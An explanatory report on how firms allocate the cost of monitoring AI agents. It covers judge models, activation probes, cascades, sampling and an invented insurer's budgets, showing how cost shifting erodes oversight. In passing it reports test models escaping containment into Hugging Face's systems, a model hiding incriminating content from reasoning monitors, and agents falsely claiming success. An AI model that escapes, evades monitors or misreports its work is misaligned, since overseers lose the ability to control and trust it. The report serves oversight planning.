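# Who pays for AI oversight inside firms, and how cost allocation can erode monitoring

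## AI oversight as a cost inside the firm

AI oversight inside a firm means checking what the firm's AI systems do and stepping in when they do something harmful. Much of it now concerns AI agents, which use large language models to carry out whole tasks by themselves, such as paying an invoice, changing a program or answering a customer. Monitoring is the part of oversight done while a system is in use. Software, a second AI model or a person can do it, and all of them cost money.

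That cost has to come out of the budget of the department that uses the agent, a central technology or security team, or head office. The choice of budget can affect how much monitoring takes place, because a manager who pays for a check and gains little from it has a reason to want less of it. No published study appears to measure this effect for AI. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, including bank compliance, workplace safety and cybersecurity, where firms have paid for checks on their own conduct for much longer.

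### One action and the checks on it

A hypothetical insurer uses an agent to handle home insurance claims. A customer reports water damage and asks for $4,000. The agent reads the photographs and the policy, concludes that the policy covers the damage, and sends an instruction to the payment system. That instruction is one action, and it may pass through four checks. Who runs these checks varies by firm, but there are common patterns.

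A log records what the agent received, what it wrote, which systems it called and when. It can't stop an action by itself, but the firm needs it to reconstruct a bad payment afterwards. The IT department or a platform team (the group that runs shared software for the rest of the firm) usually keeps the logs.

Before any money moves, the instruction goes through a guardrail, a check that can block or pause an AI system's input, output or action. The insurer's guardrail might hold every payment to a bank account that the customer changed in the past week. Platform or security teams tend to run guardrails, but the claims department has to supply a rule like this one because its staff know how claims fraud works. Guardrails are easiest to run centrally when all agents pass through one point. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes a single gateway at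 the ride-hailing company Uber. It connects the company's agents to more than 1,000 servers that offer tools and data, and it applies the same access policies to all of them.

The next part is a judge, a model that rates whether another model's actions or output are acceptable. Here it might compare the photographs with the claim and score how suspicious the payment looks. If the score is above a set threshold, the judge raises an alert and the case goes to a person. A data science team may build the judge, or the firm may buy it from a vendor. Because a judge is itself an AI model, its cost tends to grow with the amount of text it processes.

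The human reviewer opens the file and approves the payment, refuses it or asks the customer for more information. Some reviewers are experienced claims handlers from the claims department, and others are compliance staff from outside it. The reviewer's department affects how the firm records the cost. A claims handler who spends the morning on alerts settles no claims in that time, and the cost may not appear in any budget line labelled as monitoring.

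### How firms divide the money

Large firms divide themselves into business units, each with its own budget and targets, such as the invented insurer's home insurance division. Accountants have a few terms for costs that arise in one part of the firm and serve another, and the insurer can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost centre | A part of the firm that spends money and earns none directly | The security team, which has a yearly budget and no outside customers |
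| Profit centre | A part that top management judges on its revenue minus its costs | The home insurance division |
| Overhead | A cost that the firm does not trace to any one product or unit | The contract for storing logs from every system in the company |
| Showback | Reporting to a unit what its use of a service cost, without billing it | A monthly note tells the home division that judging its agent's actions cost $20,000 |
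| Chargeback | Billing a unit's budget for a service that another part of the firm provides | The $20,000 comes out of the home division's budget |
| Transfer price | The price one part of a firm charges another for a good or service | The platform team charges two cents for each action the judge reads |

Showback gives a manager information, while chargeback also changes the profit on which top management judges that manager. Firms use both for costs other than AI oversight. According to Medisetty, Uber's engineers see a running counter of what their AI sessions cost, which is showback for individuals. *Who sets the AI budget?* (Morley, 2026) reports that some firms publish each user's AI spending on an internal portal, based on a closed discussion among specialists in managing technology costs. Chargeback has become common for cloud computing. In a survey by CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking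 software, the share of firms using it rose from 45% to 64%. Those figures cover all cloud costs, of which AI monitoring would be a small part at most.

How the insurer charges for the judge matters as well as how much it charges. If it treats the judge as overhead and charges the home division the same fixed sum every month, the division saves nothing by sending fewer actions to the judge. If it instead charges two cents an action, the head of the division can raise reported profit by checking less.

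### Erosion and efficient savings

Firms sometimes have good reasons to cut monitoring costs. A cut is erosion when it suits the budget holder but the firm as a whole would not choose it. Recognising erosion requires asking whether someone would still make the cut if they bore both the full cost of the check and the full loss from whatever it would have caught.

Suppose a check on the claims agent costs $10,000 a month. If it prevents an average of $4,000 a month in losses, dropping it is an efficient saving, even though a few more bad payments will go through. Suppose instead that it prevents $50,000 a month in refunds, lawsuits and fines, which would come out of a central legal budget. If the home division pays for the check, dropping it saves the division $10,000 a month but leaves the insurer as a whole $40,000 a month worse off. Dropping the check in this second case is erosion, and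 it can happen without the division's manager intending any harm or even knowing what the legal department spends.

The division could erode monitoring without switching a check off. It could raise the judge's threshold so that fewer cases reach a reviewer. It could reduce coverage, the share of all actions that the firm checks, by leaving out some type of action. Or it could switch to a cheaper judge with lower recall, meaning that the judge catches a smaller share of the harmful actions it examines.

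However, a cheaper model is not always worse. Uber uses an AI reviewer called uReview to look for bugs in every proposed code change. Medisetty's colleagues tested a range of models on real code changes with known bugs and switched to one that cost much less per review and also scored better. On that evidence, the switch was an efficient saving. But the reported gain is in F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a reviewer's alerts that are correct), and F1 can rise while recall falls. Suppose an old model catches 80% of the bugs and half of its alerts are correct, while a new one catches 60% and 90% of its alerts are correct. F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.72, but the new model misses twice as many bugs. Nothing suggests that this happened at Uber, whose engineers score recall separately, but a firm that switches judges based on a combined score could lose recall without noticing.

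### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 many firms spent far more on AI than they had planned. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* reports that 93% of survey respondents exceeded their AI budgets. This was partly because several AI vendors switched from charging a flat fee per user to billing by the token, the small fragment of text in which models read and write. Agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while companies' token use grew by 450%. If both figures describe the same buyers, their bills rose to about 2.75 times the earlier level.

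Uber is the best-documented case. The company had urged employees to use AI coding tools as much as they could, and ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard. It spent its 2026 budget for those tools in four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* describes the exhausted budget as the company's IT budget, which would be much larger. The narrower account fits better with what Uber did next. By early June it had capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month per tool, and the cap applied only to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor (Bloomberg, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*).

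Medisetty writes that Uber's total AI spending had been roughly stable since April, even though weekly users of its AI agents grew sevenfold and their weekly requests 9.4-fold between February and August. The cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, measured on a fixed model to exclude the effect of upgrades. Uber's engineers held down spending by reusing text that a model had already processed, sending simpler work to cheaper models and making medium reasoning effort the default. They also replaced the separate allowance for each tool with one spending tier across all the interactive tools. The new system sent alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending, and anyone who needed more had to get a manager's approval.

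Rogelberg reports that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, credited engineering for the result and said it came "not because we've restricted access". The fall in unit costs supports that account, but Uber introduced the limits in the same months, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the stable total.

Other companies limited AI use too. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on internal messages and screenshots from firms including Adobe, Amazon and Atlassian. They show firms asking staff to choose less powerful models or cutting off some models entirely. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Angelo notes that Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct licences for Claude Code and moved its engineers to a tool from its subsidiary GitHub.

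These limits all apply to AI use in general, mostly coding, and none of them shows that a firm cut its monitoring. CFO Dive reports that the governance software company OneTrust surveyed 1,250 IT leaders, and 98% planned to increase their governance budgets the following year, by 24% on average. But the survey covers plans rather than actual spending, and OneTrust has a commercial interest in the result.

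The squeeze did make managers watch token use more closely. A judge that reads each of an agent's actions adds tokens to the bill, and its benefit is that an accident doesn't happen. The techniques that worked well for Uber in writing code would also make a judge cheaper, but they could make it worse, depending on the judge and the task.

### Which departments carry the cost

Good data on who pays for AI oversight is scarce. The most direct comes from a Microsoft white paper on AI security, which drew on surveys of IT and security decision-makers at large companies in mid-2024. When asked which departments would be the main contributors to the budget for new products to protect and govern AI, 63% of respondents named IT and 57% named information security (they could name more than one). Fewer named a technology department (37%), data management (23%), operations (9%), which is the closest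 of these to a business unit, or legal and compliance (7%).

These numbers call for some caution because the respondents work in or near the departments that ranked highest. They also reported expected purchases, which exclude the hours staff spend on reviews and approvals. Microsoft sells such products, and few firms regularly used agents in mid-2024.

Staff time may follow a different pattern. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) presents a survey of more than 670 people by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Respondents expected extra AI governance work to fall on teams in privacy (57%), legal and compliance (55%), security (53%) and IT (52%), and less often on product development (25%). Legal and compliance staff hardly figure among Microsoft's expected payers, though the comparison is loose because the two surveys had different respondents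 and questions. The IAPP results are consistent with *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026), which describes approvals, testing, audit trails and human review taking up time in IT, security, legal, risk and data teams. Slater-Robins adds that tokens and licences probably still cost firms more than governance does. In the IAPP survey, 64% of respondents were dissatisfied with their AI governance budget and 18% were satisfied.

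Surveys disagree about who is in charge. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a Google-funded survey of 300 IT and security professionals, found that security teams take the lead in protecting AI at 53% of organisations. A survey by the security vendor Acuvity, reported by Security Magazine, found chief information officers in the lead at 29% of firms and chief information security officers at only 14.5%. When the insurance broker Gallagher asked who manages AI risk, 47% of respondents chose IT and 12% chose "departments using AI", but its chart gives no date or sample size, so it is weak evidence. Ashley Casovan, who heads the IAPP's centre for AI governance, said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that "there isn't a consistent model yet", and acknowledged that the IAPP's own results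 are skewed because it surveys privacy professionals.

This evidence suggests that oversight is mainly a cost of central departments, and that most business units do not yet receive a bill for it. Both central departments and business units fund AI itself. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), which draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders, describes AI funding as increasingly concentrated in central technology functions, while authority over the spending remains scattered. But the leaders of individual functions put an average of 12% of their own budgets into AI in 2025, according to a survey of 1,303 people by the research company Gartner (2026). Morley reports that some departments have to find that money without any increase in their total budget, by taking it from staff, software or infrastructure. If such a department also had to pay for monitoring,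 spending on the judge and the reviewer would compete with spending on the agent they check.

Firms have begun to argue about who should pay for AI oversight. In *Who Should Pay for AI Security?* (2026), CDW asks whether the money for new controls should come from the existing security budget or from the AI programme that creates the risk. CDW, a technology reseller that also sells security services, favours leaving the matter with the head of security.

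## What monitoring costs and where the cost lands

The costs of monitoring include running a judge model, storing logs, paying people to read alerts, making some customers wait and keeping the checks up to date. Vendors invoice the firm for some of these costs, and the rest are hidden in the financial results of various departments.

### A cost sheet for the insurer

Suppose the invented insurer's claims agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month. Each action costs $0.50 in inference, the computing needed to run a trained model, so the agent costs $500,000 a month before monitoring. The insurer can buy a strong judge at $0.10 per check or a cheap one at $0.01.

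The other costs also rest on invented assumptions. Storing and searching the logs costs $0.002 per action. The judge raises an alert on 0.5% of actions, or 5,000 a month, and 500 of those alerts are real problems. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends six minutes on each alert, which costs $6. The other 4,500 alerts put customers' harmless payments on hold. A third of those customers call to ask what happened, and each call costs $6. A data scientist spends part of the month testing the judge on known cases and updating its instructions, which costs $15,000.

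| Monthly cost | Strong judge | Cheap judge | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compute | $100,000 | $10,000 | Invoice from the model vendor or cloud provider |
| Log storage | $2,000 | $2,000 | Invoice, usually to the IT department |
| Review of real problems | $3,000 | $3,000 | Hidden in claims handlers' pay |
| Review of false alarms | $27,000 | $27,000 | Hidden in claims handlers' pay |
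| Delay to customers | $9,000 | $9,000 | Hidden in the call centre's staff costs |
| Upkeep | $15,000 | $15,000 | Hidden in the data science team's salaries |
| Total | $156,000 | $66,000 | |

With either judge, $54,000 of the cost never appears on an invoice. Switching to the cheap judge cuts the invoices by 88%, from $102,000 to $12,000, but cuts the full cost by only 58%. A finance department that looks only at invoices would therefore overestimate the share of the monitoring cost it had eliminated.

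The sheet gives both judges the same alerts, but in practice the cheap judge may well raise more false ones. Each false alarm costs the insurer $8 on average, $6 for the review and $2 for calls from customers. An extra 11,250 false alarms a month, about 1.1% of all actions, would offset the $90,000 saved on compute. The home insurance division might still prefer the cheap judge if it paid for the compute and another department supplied the reviewers.

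The hidden items also matter when head office pays all the invoices. The judge then costs the home division nothing, but the division still employs the claims handlers and, say, the call centre staff. If the division raised the judge's threshold enough to halve false alarms, it would save $18,000 a month, regardless of the effect on recall.

This sheet leaves out some costs that real firms will have, such as building the monitoring system or paying extra for the detailed logs that security teams need. It also leaves out the losses that monitoring prevents, which a firm needs in order to judge whether monitoring is worth its cost.

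### OpenAI's 20%

The strong judge adds 20% to the agent's inference bill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports a similar overhead for the company's own monitoring, roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads.

OpenAI had recently widened its coverage. Earlier in the year it was already monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. It concentrated on staff use of its strongest models and on its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. Then in July, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and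 code.

After that incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, it concluded that Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

The 20% applies only to monitored inference. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute this represents. If the company monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference compute.

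The figure also counts only compute, and OpenAI's procedure takes a lot of staff time. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. A false alarm could therefore hold up an expensive training run, and the research team would bear that cost. Less serious alerts also take staff time. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in an earlier period of OpenAI's internal monitoring and went to staff for review, although many came from the company's own deliberate tests.

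In August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web. It is unclear from this statement which teams inside OpenAI give up computing capacity for the monitors. OpenAI later announced a large expansion. It released Astra on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring for model misbehaviour in all customer use that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". The announcement doesn't mention who bears this cost, and OpenAI could recover it through the general price of the model without listing it on a bill. The August promise was about research, so it is weak evidence about who will pay for monitoring customer use.

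This means a firm like the insurer may now get some monitoring with the model it buys. But a vendor's monitor is unlikely to be designed to flag a bank account changed last week, which claims staff would distrust, so the insurer would still need its own checks.

### How a cascade works

OpenAI keeps its overhead down to 20% by using a cascade, a series of checks in which a cheap one examines every action and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before people respond: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further investigation.

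An activation probe is a very small program that sorts cases into categories such as harmless and suspicious, using numbers that a model already computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe therefore adds hardly any computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

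The average cost of a two-stage cascade is easy to work out:

cost per action = price of the first check + (share passed on × price of the second check)

The insurer could run the cheap judge on every action and send the most suspicious 10% to the strong judge. That would cost $0.01 + (10% × $0.10) = $0.02 per action, or $20,000 a month, compared with $100,000 for using the strong judge on everything. The platform team's two-cent charge in the table of accounting terms could come from this arrangement.

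In a two-stage cascade, the second judge reviews only the actions that the first check flags, so it can't catch a harmful action that the first check misses. If the first check flags 90% of harmful actions and the second judge recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful actions. The first check's threshold should be low, because its false alarms lead only to a second look. A manager who raises the threshold to send fewer cases to the expensive judge saves money immediately, but the accounts don't show that the cascade now catches fewer harmful actions.

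Anthropic's published figures show how much a cascade can save. The company uses classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased compute costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. The later version, which uses a cascade, adds about 1% to compute costs.

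Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more. They then put a smaller model in front of it, which cost about a third as much per check and passed only about 10% of traffic on to the second stage. This brought the cost down to 27.8% of the original system's. Part of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering, which had already made the second stage three times cheaper.

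At that point, the small first-stage model used about 77% of the remaining compute because it still ran on everything. Replacing it with a probe cut the total to 3.5% of the original. If the original system added 23.7% to compute, the new one would add about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's round figure. During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of cases, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

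For a firm with a million actions a month, lowering the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would also mean 3,300 fewer interruptions. At the insurer's $8 per interruption, that would save $26,400 a month if all of them were false alarms.

Google found similar savings when detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that checking everything with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double running costs. Its cascade uses a probe to flag or clear the obvious cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide enough that the two may be equally accurate.

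They also report that the probe did well when it deferred to the larger model in about 8% of cases. If every case cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cost about one twelfth of the full amount. The saving can be larger because the test prompts ranged from short questions to texts of around a million tokens, and a cascade that passes mostly short prompts to the larger model costs much less. The two numbers may also describe different settings of the cascade.

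Neither company's percentage includes the fixed cost of developing its monitoring. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's final system. At Google, training a probe directly on very long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that didn't need training on long texts. Google and Anthropic can spread such costs over an enormous number of conversations, but the insurer can't, because it has only a million actions.

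### Why the figures differ so widely

A monitor tested in *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, October 2026) used between 4.0 and 63.9 times as much computation as the monitored agent's own turn, far more than overheads of 1% or 20%. Before each action, the monitor reads the agent's history and written reasoning, then reasons about whether the agent has permission.

Most of that range comes from differences between the agents. The monitor needed almost the same amount of computation in all four tests, reading roughly 4,000 tokens each time. The agents all ran on fairly small open models, but their computation per turn varied by a factor of about 19. If the insurer's agent used a big commercial model, the same monitor would add a much smaller percentage because the agent itself would use far more computation.

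The monitor was also slow, at 33 seconds per call. That may not matter for an overnight batch of claims, but an agent that waits for approval on twenty actions in a row would lose 11 minutes. A probe in the same study took less than a tenth of a second. Once the agent had written out its plan, the text monitor was about as accurate as the probe or slightly better, so the probe's advantage at that stage was mainly cost and speed. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest using the probe on every action and sending only flagged ones to a slower model or a person, which is again a cascade.

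The insurer may not have that option, because a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers. These tests used models with downloadable weights for that reason. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually receives only text. The vendor can then use the cheapest kind of monitoring, while the customer has to pay for another model to read everything again. According to an earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to inference costs.

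The cost of monitoring also depends on what the checks look for. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that the cheap systems at Anthropic and Google both address misuse, where people try to get dangerous help from a model, and not models that misbehave on their own. A request for help with a weapon is often recognisable from the conversation. But whether an agent's payment is legitimate may depend on a policy document, an earlier email and what the agent did ten steps before, so the judge has more to read and work out.

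The table applies the published overheads to the insurer's $0.50 action.

| Monitoring | Reported compute cost | Cost on a $0.50 action | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% of monitored inference | $0.10 | Misbehaviour by the model |
| Anthropic, first version | 23.7% | $0.12 | Misuse by people |
| Anthropic, later version | About 1% | $0.005 | Misuse by people |
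| Kramár and colleagues, comparable model checks everything | Up to 100% | $0.50 | Misuse by people |
| Kramár and colleagues, cascade | About one fiftieth of the larger model's cost | $0.01 | Misuse by people |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | 4.0 to 63.9 times the agent's turn | $2 to $32 | Unauthorised actions by the agent |

The last row is a calculation rather than a forecast, because the small agents in that study would cost far less than $0.50 per action. For a firm that wants to catch its own agent's mistakes, OpenAI's 20% is probably the best starting point for a budget. The 1% figure comes from a narrower task and a company that has access to its own model's internals.

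### How much live traffic firms judge

OpenAI's near-complete monitoring of its internal coding agents is unlikely to be typical, because the company develops the models, has its own supply of computing power and has a particular reason to worry about what its agents do. There are few public figures on how much live traffic ordinary firms evaluate, and the surveys of budgets and responsibilities described earlier are not enough to determine the share.

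Vendors of evaluation software often advise firms to judge a sample of 5 to 10% of live traffic. Vendors have an interest in keeping the sample small, because a customer who had to pay for a judge on every action might decide that the whole product was too expensive.

The advice makes sense for measuring quality. A 10% sample of the insurer's traffic contains 100,000 actions, which is plenty for estimating how often the agent makes common mistakes. But sampling works badly for stopping harm. If 200 of the million actions are harmful, a random 10% sample will contain about 20 of them, and even a perfect judge would miss the other 180. If one action a month is disastrous, the sample will miss it nine months out of ten.

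For the same $10,000 a month, the insurer could run the cheap judge on everything. Even with a recall of 50%, it would catch 100 of the 200 harmful actions. One advantage of running the strong judge on a sample is that it may find kinds of mistakes that the cheap judge always misses.

Firms can also choose which actions to check. Suppose 50,000 of the agent's actions move money and the rest look up policies or draft letters. Checking every payment with the strong judge would cost $5,000 a month, the same as checking a random 5% of all actions. Coverage would be 5% either way, so that percentage alone gives little idea of how well a firm is protected.

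### Falling prices

If the price of inference keeps falling, firms deciding who pays for a judge could be arguing over very little money. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* describes a report that OpenAI's engineers more than halved the cost of running its models for visitors without an account, although it is unclear whether the full product would see similar savings.

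Specialised chips could cut monitoring costs much further. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip designed together with the small language models it runs. Its developers estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than a current Nvidia chip serving the same twelve users. A guard model on it would return a verdict in a millisecond or less. But nobody has manufactured the chip yet, the estimates are the developers' own, and they say that better-tuned software on the Nvidia chip would cut the advantage by about half. Energy is also only part of what a customer pays. The design suits small models that answer quickly, so it may help more with the first stage of a cascade than with a judge that has to reason about a long history.

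Cheaper inference lowers the price of both the agent and the judge. If both become ten times cheaper, the strong judge still adds 20% to the bill. Choosing the cheap judge then saves $9,000 a month instead of $90,000, which weakens the temptation to choose it, but only if the number of actions stays the same.

Falling token prices probably won't reduce what companies spend on monitoring, because on Bain's figures their token use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports that researchers at OpenAI use around $600 worth of tokens a day, and some more than $7,000. Monitoring that added 20% to $600 would cost $120 per researcher per day. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive describes cost as "all of a sudden a huge issue" for customers and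 expects the next step to be AI that runs constantly without waiting for a request. Such agents would produce far more actions to check.

The checks may also have to become more thorough. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. A judge that relies on this reasoning could need more context or computation to reach the same recall, which would offset part of the savings from falling prices.

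Staff costs don't fall when tokens get cheaper. If inference became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the insurer would pay $50,000 a month for its agent and $66,000, mostly in salaries, to monitor it with the strong judge. If the cheaper agent then took ten times as many actions and the alert rate stayed the same, reviews and customer calls would cost $390,000 a month, nearly four times as much as the judge. A better judge could reduce false alarms, and another model could take over some of the reviews. Until then, the home division would save more by raising the threshold than by buying a cheaper judge.

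## What a business unit does when it is charged

Suppose head office bills the invented insurer's home insurance division for monitoring the claims agent. The division's manager must then decide whether each check is worth its price. The best choice for the division may not be the best one for the insurer, and a short calculation shows when the two differ.

### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if nobody catches it, q the judge's recall and c the cost of one check. The insurer's average gain from checking an action is

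p × q × L − c

The division sees only part of the benefit and perhaps only part of the cost. Its loss share, f, is the fraction of the loss from a missed harmful action that falls on its own budget. Its cost share, k, is the fraction of the monitoring cost that head office charges to it. The division's gain is

f × p × q × L − k × c

The insurer should buy a check that prevents more than $1 of losses for every dollar it costs. A division that pays a share k of the cost and bears a share f of the losses wants the check only if the check prevents more than k/f dollars of losses per dollar of cost. If k equals f, the division and the insurer want the same checks. If the division pays the whole cost and bears a fifth of the losses, k/f is 5, and the division will erode monitoring by turning down every check that returns between $1 and $5 per dollar. The division will still want a check that returns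 $20 per dollar, and it should turn down one that returns 50 cents.

Suppose that one action in 20,000 is harmful and costs $10,000 if nobody catches it. A million actions a month then include 50 harmful ones, which could cost $500,000, or $0.50 per action. This calculation ignores the smaller problems that make up most of the 500 real problems on the earlier cost sheet. The strong judge costs $0.10 and has a recall of 80%, so it prevents $0.40 of losses per action. The cheap judge costs $0.01 and has a recall of 40%, so it prevents $0.20. The division's loss share is 0.2.

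| Gain per action | Strong judge | Cheap judge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer as a whole | $0.40 − $0.10 = $0.30 | $0.20 − $0.01 = $0.19 | Strong |
| Division paying the full cost (k = 1) | $0.08 − $0.10 = −$0.02 | $0.04 − $0.01 = $0.03 | Cheap |
| Division paying a fifth (k = 0.2) | $0.08 − $0.02 = $0.06 | $0.04 − $0.002 = $0.038 | Strong |

A division that pays the full cost picks the cheap judge, and this leaves the insurer worse off by $0.11 per action, or $110,000 a month. The division saves $90,000 on the judge and absorbs $40,000 of the extra losses, so it comes out $50,000 ahead. The other $160,000 of extra losses falls on the rest of the insurer.

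The cost share doesn't have to match the loss share. Moving from the cheap judge to the strong one costs $0.09 and prevents another $0.20 of losses, a return of about $2.20 per dollar. If the division bears 20% of the losses, it would still choose the strong judge when charged up to 44% of the cost. If it had to pay the full cost, it would need to bear at least 45% of the losses to make the same choice.

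A division that pays a smaller share of monitoring costs than of losses can end up asking for too much monitoring. If head office pays for everything, the division will want any judge that catches a little more. A judge with 90% recall that cost $0.50 per action would cost the insurer $0.05 more than it prevented in losses. The division would still ask for it, because it would gain $0.09 per action, compared with $0.08 from the strong judge.

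Economists have studied the same problem in insurance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) repeats an example from Greenwald and Stiglitz in which homeowners with fire insurance spend too little on preventing fires because they bear little of the loss. A government subsidy for fire extinguishers can then make sense, because it brings the homeowner's share of the cost of prevention closer to their share of the loss.

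Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the "agency costs" of delegation as the sum of what you spend on monitoring the people who act for you, what they spend on binding themselves, and the residual loss from decisions you wouldn't have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to AI agents. Giving an agent more freedom lowers the monitoring cost, because people review less, and raises the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong. Even without bad intentions, an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The insurer does best at the level of freedom that minimizes the total. A division that pays for all the monitoring but only a fifth of the residual loss will choose more freedom than that.

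### Cutting coverage

The division could keep the strong judge but use it on fewer actions. At full coverage, the judge costs $100,000 a month and catches 40 of the 50 harmful actions. On a random 5% of actions, it costs $5,000 and catches an average of two. The insurer's monthly gain from the judge drops from $300,000 to $15,000, while the division's loss from paying for it falls from $20,000 to $1,000.

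The division would do better to check nothing than to check a random 5% of its traffic. Random sampling reduces costs and benefits in the same proportion, so checks are worth paying for on either every action or none. If the division still checks 5%, it probably does so to measure quality or to meet a minimum requirement.

Coverage is easy to cut because it is often a single setting. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* describes adjustable sampling rates as a way to balance coverage against computing cost. MLflow's *Automatic Evaluation*, a guide to an open-source tool for managing AI systems, recommends a high rate during development and a lower one in production if costs require it. Another MLflow guide suggests that busy systems can score as little as 1% of live traffic. At that rate, the insurer's strong judge would catch one harmful action every two and a half months.

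Many firms may never have had much monitoring to cut. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 44.8% of organisations with agents in production ran evaluations on live traffic and 22.8% did no evaluation. These figures don't distinguish firms that reduced their monitoring from firms that had little to begin with.

The guide to automatic evaluation also recommends concentrating on high-value or high-risk cases, which can remove the conflict between the division and the insurer. If all 50 harmful actions are among the agent's 50,000 payments, each check of a payment by the strong judge prevents $8 of losses on average, and the division would have borne $1.60 of that. The division would therefore pay the full $0.10 per check, and the judge would still catch 40 harmful actions a month.

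### Switching to a cheaper judge

A switch to a cheaper judge is harder to notice because coverage stays at 100%. How much recall the firm loses depends on how it saves the money, and the evidence is mixed.

A judge can become much less accurate when it is given less to read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where the agent had to confirm that a customer was eligible before paying a refund. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one deliberate mistake each. A mid-sized model that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. With the full record and instructions to check each step, the same model flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones.

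The reply-only judge's 61% recall overstates how well it detected mistakes. Four of the six types of mistake, such as refunding the right amount without checking eligibility, left the reply unchanged. For those four types, the judge was no more likely to flag a run with the mistake than the same run without it. A manager who shortened what the judge reads would save tokens and might still be able to report 61% recall.

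Mohammadi also tried a smaller model from a different family, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but it was useless because it flagged every correct run too. The test used only one prompt and one small model, so it can't show whether the model's size caused this. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the mid-sized judge roughly tripled the computing time with no measurable gain.

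Other tests are more favourable to cheap judges. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) found that the smallest model tested caught about the same share of dangerous agent actions as more capable models, which mainly raised fewer false alarms. On a realistic set of actions, four judges from two providers were right about 84 to 85% of the time, compared with 48% for fixed rules. If the insurer's judges followed this pattern, the cheap one would catch as much as the strong one but give reviewers more false alarms to check. But Yang used a curated set of actions, and a live claims system could be harder.

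*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a larger advantage for a cheap method of finding cases where an agent wrongly claims success in a benchmark of simulated customer-service work. A simple detector that needed no graphics chip ran more than 3,000 times faster than the language-model judges. When each method could flag 10% of cases, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the strongest judge found 13%. So a lower price alone is weak evidence that monitoring has eroded.

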